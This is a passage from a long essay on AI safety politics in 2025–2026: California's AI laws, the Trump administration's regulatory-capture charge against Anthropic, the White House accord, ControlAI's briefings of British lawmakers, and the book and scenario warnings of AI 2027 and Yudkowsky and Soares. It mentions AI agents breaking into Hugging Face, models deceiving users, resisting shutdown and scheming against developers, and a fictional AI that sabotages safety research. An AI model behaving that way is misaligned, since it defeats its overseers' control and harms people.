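The content of the bills explains much more. SB 53 had the same author and the same governor as SB 1047, and it became law well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so that incident can't explain its passage. The biggest change was that SB 53 required less of developers, and the 2026 laws required even less. Congress's failure to pass a comparable law for another year may also have helped SB 53, but comparing only two bills can't separate the two influences.

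Circumstances seem to have mattered more in September 2026. On 18 September, nine days after signing the auditing laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward some of their deadlines by about a year. It also raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside the leading AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Opponents had used the same phrase against Wiener's shutdown clause two years earlier. Newsom was considering stronger measures than those he had just signed, after a summer of security failures and in the month Jacob Coxon resigned. These measures are still only possibilities, however, and the federal government has become hostile to state AI laws. A better test would be whether Newsom or his successor signs a bill that makes the audits compulsory, and whether OpenAI still supports it.

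## The US government's rejection of safety warnings and the charge of regulatory capture

Newsom agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe but objected to the remedy. Donald Trump's administration has mostly rejected the warning itself. Its officials say AI companies keep giving it because they want rules that will shut out their competitors. American and British officials had talked very differently in 2023.

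### From Bletchley to Paris

A week before the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, used the campaigners' word to argue, as their critics did, that harm to individuals matters too. She asked whether it isn't "existential for him" when an elderly man loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

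Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his best-known line, that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The change of mood began before Vance's speech, as the French hosts had already dropped "safety" from the event's name and called it the AI Action Summit.

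*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a favourable opinion piece, quotes Vance's assurance that not all worries about safety "go out the window", but he said little about which ones should stay. His main examples of bad regulation were the European Union's rules on online content and personal data, which have almost nothing to do with losing control of AI. He also promised that AI "will never replace human beings", but he had no better evidence for this forecast than there was for the ones he was dismissing.

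Vance had already made the capture argument in the speech. He said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", and he promised to protect start-ups and graduate students. He also said that when a huge incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the incumbent. That is a sensible question, and the rest of the speech made it fairly clear that he thought they would help the incumbent. Adamson and Madhani (2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration.

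### New names for two institutes

The British and American governments had both set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, mainly to test advanced models. Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The British institute kept most of its work. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute formed a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control, the campaigners' central concern. The American administration's dislike of work on bias is a more likely reason for the shift away from that subject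 than anyone's fear of extinction. The shift therefore isn't good evidence for the distraction charge, that talk of extinction would crowd out present harms such as bias.

The American institute changed more. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained when he announced the new name that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would still sign voluntary testing agreements with developers, but it was to study "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" largely excludes dangers that nobody has yet seen. The centre would also serve American industry by assessing foreign AI systems and resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American ones.

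In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a test of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they processed. This was safety research in all but name, although the choice of DeepSeek also suited a government that wanted other countries to buy American AI.

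### Sacks against Clark

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media). He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's worries.

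David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was hurting start-ups.

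Clark called the attack "perplexing", since Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, issued a formal rebuttal (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He aligned himself with Vance and pointed out that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

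Sacks had been making a milder version of the charge since May. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Anthropic, quotes a podcast in which he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" and said that companies were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence. "The question is why?" he asked. A company could exaggerate from sincere fear, so Sacks needed evidence about motive to show that the exaggeration was an attempt at regulatory capture.

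His claim about the "state regulatory frenzy" was much too strong. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, many on subjects such as deepfakes and hiring software. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, but that policy began with Wiener's SB 1047, not with the company.

### Does the capture argument work?

The charge of regulatory capture has three premises: Anthropic benefits from the rules it supports, those rules burden its rivals more than they burden Anthropic, and the company spreads fear to get them adopted. The first two can be true even if the third is false, because people often believe in policies that make them money.

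Anthropic's record on particular measures is the best place to start.

| Measure | Anthropic's position | Who would bear the burden |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Sought a weaker bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Developers spending more than $100 million to train a model |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed | States; developers would have had fewer rules |
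| SB 53, 2025 | Endorsed | Mainly developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million |
| Limits on selling advanced chips to China | Supports | Chinese developers and American chipmakers |
| Federal oversight with testing before release, 2026 | Supports, according to Sacks | Depends on which models need testing |

SB 53 does not fit the theory of regulatory capture well. Its heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and a handful of companies at least as rich. A start-up with revenue of $20 million that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under it. Anthropic also asked Wiener in 2024 to remove SB 1047's proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, which a company hoping to capture a regulator would be unlikely to do.

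The regulatory capture theory is more plausible for chips and open-weight models. Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it does not release, so free open-weight models compete with it directly. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Sacks said treating Chinese open-weight models as stolen property would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. He noted that the American start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor had both built on a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. If a rule made such models unusable, Anthropic would probably gain customers, and small American companies would lose a cheap starting point. But Anthropic's case against China rests largely on national security, so its commercial interest here is weak evidence about why it warns of extinction.

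Sacks made an even stronger complaint in August 2026. He said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were behind a plan for an AI version of FINRA, the body through which Wall Street regulates its own brokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, because models would have to wait for testing before release. If the wait were two months, a company with a popular model could keep selling it, while a start-up with six months of cash would lose a third of its time. But hardly any start-ups would have to wait if the plan covered only the few most capable models. The capability threshold therefore matters more than Amodei's motives, and a critic who worries about start-ups could ask for a high one.

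Lobbying records show that the companies issuing warnings do not lobby as a bloc. Sam Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year. This supports the subtler charge that a company can welcome regulation in general while resisting a specific bill. According to federal disclosures, Anthropic spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025 and Meta spent about $26 million. Meta had opposed SB 1047 and largely dismissed talk of extinction, so anyone who distrusts positions backed by money has more reason to distrust Meta's than Anthropic's.

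The premise about motive is the weakest, mainly because Amodei, Elon Musk and Altman were discussing the danger before they had AI companies to protect. Scott Alexander, who shares the fear of AI, collects their early statements in Astral Codex Ten. Amodei debated the risk of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any AI business. Altman wrote that governments should regulate superhuman machine intelligence in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI.

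But a founder who sincerely feared AI early on may still fear it and also prefer the version of a law that suits his business now. So Alexander goes too far when he calls the capture story "clearly false", and some of his evidence is imprecise. He says that over half of surveyed AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similar disaster, but the share ranged from 38 to 51 per cent depending on the wording of the question. He also writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio had ties to a major AI company, although Hinton had spent a decade at Google. Still, Hinton left that job to speak out, and Bengio is an academic, so the capture theory doesn't explain well why either of them agrees with Amodei.

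Sacks is a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies. By his own standard, those investments would be a reason to discount his opposition to regulation.

### Trump's reply in September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay on pacing AI development prompted President Trump to respond. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that on 13 September Trump played down calls to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Scribner (2026) notes in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* that this was his third such reply in three days. He also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it with his own impeachments, according to the extract in Corky (2026),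 *Trump Says He Is the Only Guardrail Needed for AI*.

A president can't inspect a company's unreleased model himself, so he would need someone to test it and tell him the result. His government had recognized this in June, when he ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before their release.

Trump's more serious argument is that if America slows down and China does not, China may take the lead, which he thinks would be worse than the danger from AI itself. Amodei agrees with much of this. In the same essay he wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and he wanted to keep the limits on chip sales so that America could slow down without losing its lead. But he wants to use some of that lead to make time for safety work, while Trump wants to extend it.

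The size of America's lead in AI is unclear. Trump says America is ahead of everyone, while Castillo and Chan report that Chinese models are, by some measures, just as capable. A small lead makes it riskier for America to pause alone. It is also a reason to seek an agreement with China, since it would then be too risky for either country to stop without the other.

Sacks, by then a co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, instead told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Townhall, 2026) reproduces his post of 13 September. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, so they needed nobody's permission. If they refused to slow down without new regulation, he argued, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

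This is a fair challenge, because a company that believes its next model is dangerous can decline to build it. But Sacks undermines his own argument on antitrust. He mocked the two companies for wanting relief from antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", then wrote a few lines later that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it". Competition law generally treats an agreement between the two biggest rivals to hold back their products as a cartel, so their lawyers had reason to ask for relief. Either company could slow down alone, but it would risk falling behind the other, which is the problem the warnings describe.

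A day later Sacks told CBS News that Amodei should explain how to make AI safe or "step aside", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. He also said that China would "race ahead" if America paused all development. He had good reason to worry about that, but the worry is hard to reconcile with telling the two leading companies to go ahead.

### What China called fearmongering

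Beijing objected at least as much to what Amodei said about China as to what he said about AI, although many reports said that it had dismissed the warnings as fearmongering. On 14 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, about Amodei's essay, which had called for curbs on China's access to chips. Guo answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* attacked the essay as a "Cold War playbook".

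Chinese officials also warn about AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that weekend that AI in hostile hands could threaten political and ideological security and critical infrastructure. He wanted China to move faster on its system for managing AI security risks. He mainly feared that enemies would use AI against the state, not that machines would escape control.

Eleven days after Guo's remark, following a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China calls the latter simply the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. According to a headline on the Czech news site that published *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the two leaders agreed on the need for safety measures. Sacks had written that China was "very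 unlikely" to join a global agreement. The dialogue is far short of such an agreement, but it weakens the assumption that Beijing would never discuss the subject.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

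The one-page accord asks companies for four layers of control (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Companies should monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop the models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it independently, and a committee of the board should read the audits and make the company fix any faults. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism.

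Two weeks after calling the fear of AI a hoax, Trump endorsed outside audits, which SB 1047 would have required and SB 53 left out. The clause about unintended access covers exactly what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The administration evidently accepts that models can misbehave, but wants remedies to be voluntary and not to require anyone to slow down.

The accord also deserves the scrutiny that Sacks gives to Anthropic. Six of the richest technology companies will choose their own auditors and plan to coordinate through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. Small rivals have no vote in the Forum. The accord places no obligations on them, so it does not create a barrier against them, but any later law may be based on what the six companies wrote.

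Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that, on the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. This will confuse people, because campaigners use the word for something that nobody has built yet, while the government's term also covers the chatbot on America.gov that helps people find public services. A prohibition on superintelligence sounds absurd to anyone who thinks the word means a chatbot like that.

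### October to December 2026

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies.

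One of its vice-chairs, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator. He has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat". He has also opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify. Unlike Trump's, his approach is consistent, because he treats the companies' requests with suspicion and still holds them to existing law.

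The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The task force's founding memorandum focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). In the memorandum, the department also promises to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in early December the accord's signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the signatories "aim" to hold the first meeting of each board committee by the same date. These deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has done what it agreed to, but the government has not said what happens if it hasn't.

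The capture charge has lasted longer than the accord. After Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, accused it of "rigging the rules" and listed former Biden officials it had hired. One of them, Elizabeth Kelly, was the first director of the American AI safety institute. It is fair to question her move, since officials who expect to join a company may treat it leniently. But hiring Biden's former officials could bring Anthropic little influence once Trump was president, and its warnings had made it enemies in his administration.

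### Republicans who want restrictions

Some Republicans disagree with Trump on AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the ten-year ban on state AI laws from his budget bill, after the Republican Marsha Blackburn turned against the ban. That September Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of the AI companies, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of the most advanced AI to submit their systems to the Energy Department for testing before release, including tests for loss of control. Their bill went well beyond SB 53, which Sacks's allies attributed to Anthropic's scheming.

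Steve Bannon goes further and signed the 2025 statement calling for superintelligence to be prohibited. He agrees with Sacks that technology executives use politics to enrich themselves, but he thinks the executives around Trump are doing it by blocking regulation. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI and wants the government to write the rules without them. People who fear regulatory capture have reason to watch who drafts a law, but they can still want a much stricter law than the companies do.

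Trump has so far followed Sacks, even though 67 per cent of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Bannon and Hawley have influence with Trump's voters, but neither runs a federal agency. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that Congress had refused to ban.

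## Briefing British lawmakers in person

ControlAI is a British non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Since late 2024, its staff have asked members of the UK Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for in-person meetings of about 45 minutes. They explain why AI might cause human extinction, then ask the lawmaker to sign a short statement. By May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed. About three people did this work full-time, from outside the lawmakers' offices, unlike the Horizon fellows in Congress.

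### From a cold email to a briefing

Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work in Parliament, described that work up to May 2025 in the essay *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, and up to February 2026 in a second essay, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. García Martínez first looked for lawmakers with a known interest in AI, found this slow, and began writing to others cold. She kept following up, because unanswered emails had often just been lost in a full inbox. She also tried to end each meeting by asking which colleagues might be interested.

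She advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because the lawmaker will ask how she knows. She showed lawmakers the Center for AI Safety's 2023 one-sentence statement and its list of signatories. She explained who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were and pointed out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some lawmakers noticed Bill Gates's name on their own. She then explained what might be worrying the people who build the technology.

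Her most useful phrase was that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a neural network learns from data, and its makers cannot tell how it works just by looking at it. Lawmakers were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being switched off, no engineer programmed it to.

She also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show they are safe before the public uses them. This is a good argument for testing AI before release, but legislators would still need to know what test to require. Engineers can load a bridge with several times its expected traffic, while there is no agreed equivalent for an AI system that might outwit its testers.

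As evidence, she used press cuttings, which lawmakers often asked to keep, and a two-minute video from Apollo Research about an experiment in which AI models schemed against their developers. She also brought a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87 per cent of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Lawmakers generally responded well to the poll, though few people would tell a pollster that they opposed such a requirement.

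ControlAI also gives the public a tool for emailing their representatives. British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, and the emails alone produced about five to ten signatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature. García Martínez thinks the emails achieved more than this by making the issue more pressing for MPs who then agreed to meet. Both could be right, since an email can help get a meeting without getting a signature.

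### What lawmakers knew and what they doubted

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the lawmakers she met in the first months were only somewhat familiar with AI. Many had used ChatGPT for something like help with a speech. Their offices could do little to inform them, because an MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

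Some lawmakers suspected that technology executives were exaggerating to attract investment. García Martínez considers this a fair concern and replies that Hinton left Google to speak out and that some employees gave up valuable shares to do the same. Her answer is reasonable, but she invites the objection by using the executives' names to impress people in her opening. A lawmaker who discounts Sam Altman's warning because of his financial interest should also take him off the list of authorities, which would still include Hinton and Bengio.

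Another lawmaker assumed that a company's board would stop it from building something unacceptably dangerous. García Martínez would ask whether boards always prevent harm. She could also have mentioned competitive pressure.

Her answer to defeatism is weaker. Some lawmakers said that governments had little hope of managing AI because they had not even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. She replies that governments should act now because nobody can uninvent a technology. That is a reason to hurry, but it does not show that governments could manage AI after failing at an easier task.

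Others thought a machine would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers, but it only has to work out that their plan doesn't serve its goals.

By her account, a lawmaker's party made little difference to how the meetings went. A background in computer science, an interest in environmental problems or a child who worked in technology mattered more. One parliamentarian interrupted her halfway through to ask what they were supposed to do about it, and in later meetings she brought up practical steps much earlier.

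### Counting the signatures

When ControlAI first showed its statement to MPs and staffers, they said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Lawmakers did sign it, partly because of its wording. The statement reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction from AI a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. Signatories themselves claim only that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. The statement doesn't mention a ban, and a Labour MP could sign it simply to hold a Labour government to its word.

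The figures come from García Martínez's essays, from ControlAI's own report for 2025 (Andrea, 2026, *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*) and from lgonza.

| Date | Briefings | Public supporters | Share who signed after a briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 lawmakers | About 25, calculated from the share | 1 in 3 |
| Early 2026 | 140 first briefings, 14 of them with staff only | More than 100 | About 1 in 2 |
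| 5 May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 | 48.5% |

Of the 125 supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. lgonza does not break them down by party, but the names on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include the Conservative former AI minister Viscount Camrose, Labour's Anneliese Dodds, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron.

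The 48.5 per cent share leaves out everyone who signed without a meeting or before the meeting began. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce only about 78 supporters, even if each were with a different lawmaker, so dozens of the 125 supporters probably signed without a briefing first. According to García Martínez, once 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, they began introducing colleagues, and others found it easier to join people they trusted. A signature given because a trusted friend has signed is weaker evidence that the argument itself is persuasive.

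The people who accepted meetings were not typical either. The House of Commons has 650 members, and about 59 of the 140 first briefings were with MPs or their staff. People who gave 45 minutes to an unfamiliar charity were probably more curious about its subject than those who ignored four emails, so probably less than half of the remaining MPs would sign.

lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and finds it among the fastest in recent British politics. The evaluation isn't independent, as it openly acknowledges: it comes from members of a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, ControlAI commented on a draft, and most of the data about the campaign are ControlAI's own. It also counts sixteen months from December 2024, although García Martínez dates the first briefings to September.

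The comparison looks different if it covers only MPs, whose votes matter most. ControlAI had recruited about 46 of them in those sixteen months, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, recruited 192 in about five and a half years, which is about the same rate. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, recruited 87 in a single year. ControlAI's result is still impressive, because every MP already knew about the other two campaigns' causes.

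### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has repeated the method in Canada, where one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. It asks more of Canadian politicians than it asked of British ones, because its Canadian statement calls for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. Committees of the Canadian Parliament have held hearings on the subject. The witnesses included two people from ControlAI and others from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, so the hearings show that campaigners got access to legislators but do not show that they convinced them.

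In the United States, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices by the spring of 2026. García Martínez quotes an American advocate, who writes as Mass_Driver and found similar ignorance there. At least five offices didn't know that whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers, and one official in a member's district office asked for help explaining what a data centre is.

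Mass_Driver and García Martínez both argue for more spending on advocacy, which gives them a reason to remember the offices that knew least. They also met only people who agreed to see them. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians are too polite to call a briefing stupid. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen legislators would avoid these problems.

### What Parliament and the government did

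After signing, the campaign's supporters soon began making their case in Parliament and in print. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence, one of them about an international moratorium. In February the Labour peer Lord Hunt argued in Transformer for a moratorium (Hunt, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). A former defence secretary argued for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He was retiring from Parliament, however, and had little to lose.

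Concern also came from outside ControlAI. According to the House of Lords Library, a question for debate about keeping advanced AI controllable cited the head of MI5, who had warned that autonomous systems might evade human oversight.

In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the Lords. In September the government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). That is a fair objection to cutting off a foreign chatbot, but it doesn't apply to shutting down an out-of-control system running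 in a British data centre.

On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, which ControlAI had drafted, to ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seeking a ban abroad. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). That could include systems well short of superintelligence in the usual sense. Because a system's abilities are hard to predict, the bill would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors".

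Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The letter is better evidence of conviction than the 125 signatures, because it asked for a ban that the government opposed. But it came at the end of a summer of security failures, and in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, so it can't be credited to the briefings alone.

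The government said the bill was not the right approach. It was due for a second reading, its first full debate, on 13 November, but bills from backbenchers rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time (Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). ControlAI had mostly persuaded people who could raise the subject, not the ministers who could legislate on it. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and roughly one with ControlAI.

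In December 2025 the government maintained that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. Its update on AI policy of 7 September 2026 still listed no bill for the most powerful models. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee was concerned with threats to human rights in general, so its support for legislation does not mean it shared ControlAI's fear of extinction.

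The Labour MP Darren Jones also wrote an open letter about the "unsafe development of super intelligence". He argued that governments had to step in whether or not the companies' warnings were genuine (Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

By October ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his response. He will chair a cabinet committee on AI and try to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

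ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office under Burnham's predecessor, but Burnham attributed his concern to the AI Security Institute and to conversations with the heads of AI companies. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the institute believes, but is not certain, that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control them. The week before, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had also forced some government services offline, and Burnham said the attack had involved AI tools.

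Like Newsom in California, Burnham accepted much of the warning but not the campaigners' remedy. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered to help them test their models, but announced no binding regulation of the most powerful systems. He did promise to pass the cyber security bill, which mainly tightens the rules for data centres and for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water.

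## A scenario and a book written for general readers

In 2025, two groups of people who fear superintelligence tried to give the public the whole argument, rather than the conclusion and few reasons that fit in a 45-minute briefing. They did so in nearly opposite ways. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), published online in April, is a story with dates, forecasts and two endings. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), published five months later, states its conclusion in the title and defends it with analogies and parables.

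### A story with two endings

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its AI research. China steals OpenBrain's best model early in 2027, which narrows OpenBrain's lead, and by December OpenBrain has superintelligence. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. One of them quits and leaks the evidence to *The New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow development.

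In one ending, the race continues, AI systems gradually gain control, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI, and humanity survives, partly by luck.

*AI 2027* says that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and its team wanted to make predictions that others could check. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish it. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. When Jasmine Sun told Kokotajlo that some critics call the scenario science fiction, he answered that the events were the team's best guess and that only the storytelling was meant to entertain.

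They wrote the fatal ending first. Lifland said they added the other ending partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were. They also tried to write an ending in which humanity survived without needing luck, but it required a long slowdown, and they couldn't think of a plausible way for governments to agree to one.

Writing a story means settling questions that its authors would rather leave open. Kokotajlo's team had to give the AI a particular goal, and Lifland recalls giving the one they chose perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance. The deaths are a more serious case. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50 per cent, because keeping people alive would require very little of it, and he says many of the authors were close to 50 per cent when they wrote. So a reader who remembers only the mass death remembers an outcome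 that one of the main authors thinks probably wouldn't happen even if AI took over.

### An argument without hedges

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that engineers grow AI systems rather than design them, and so cannot choose what the systems will want. They expect a superintelligence to pursue aims that humans would find alien, and keeping humans alive would not be the best way to achieve those aims. Humanity would get only one attempt, they argue, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. On its page for the book, the British publisher calls superintelligence a "global suicide bomb".

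They chose this tone deliberately. "We do not mean that as hyperbole," they write of their title, as quoted in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander writes that more moderate campaigners think caution keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might turn against AI if somebody stated the case bluntly. He adds that both camps believe what they say, and that each also thinks its own version is better publicity. Soares said in the summer of 2025 that he was concentrating much more on "awareness raising" than on research, according to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025).

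### Readers, viewers and a vice-president

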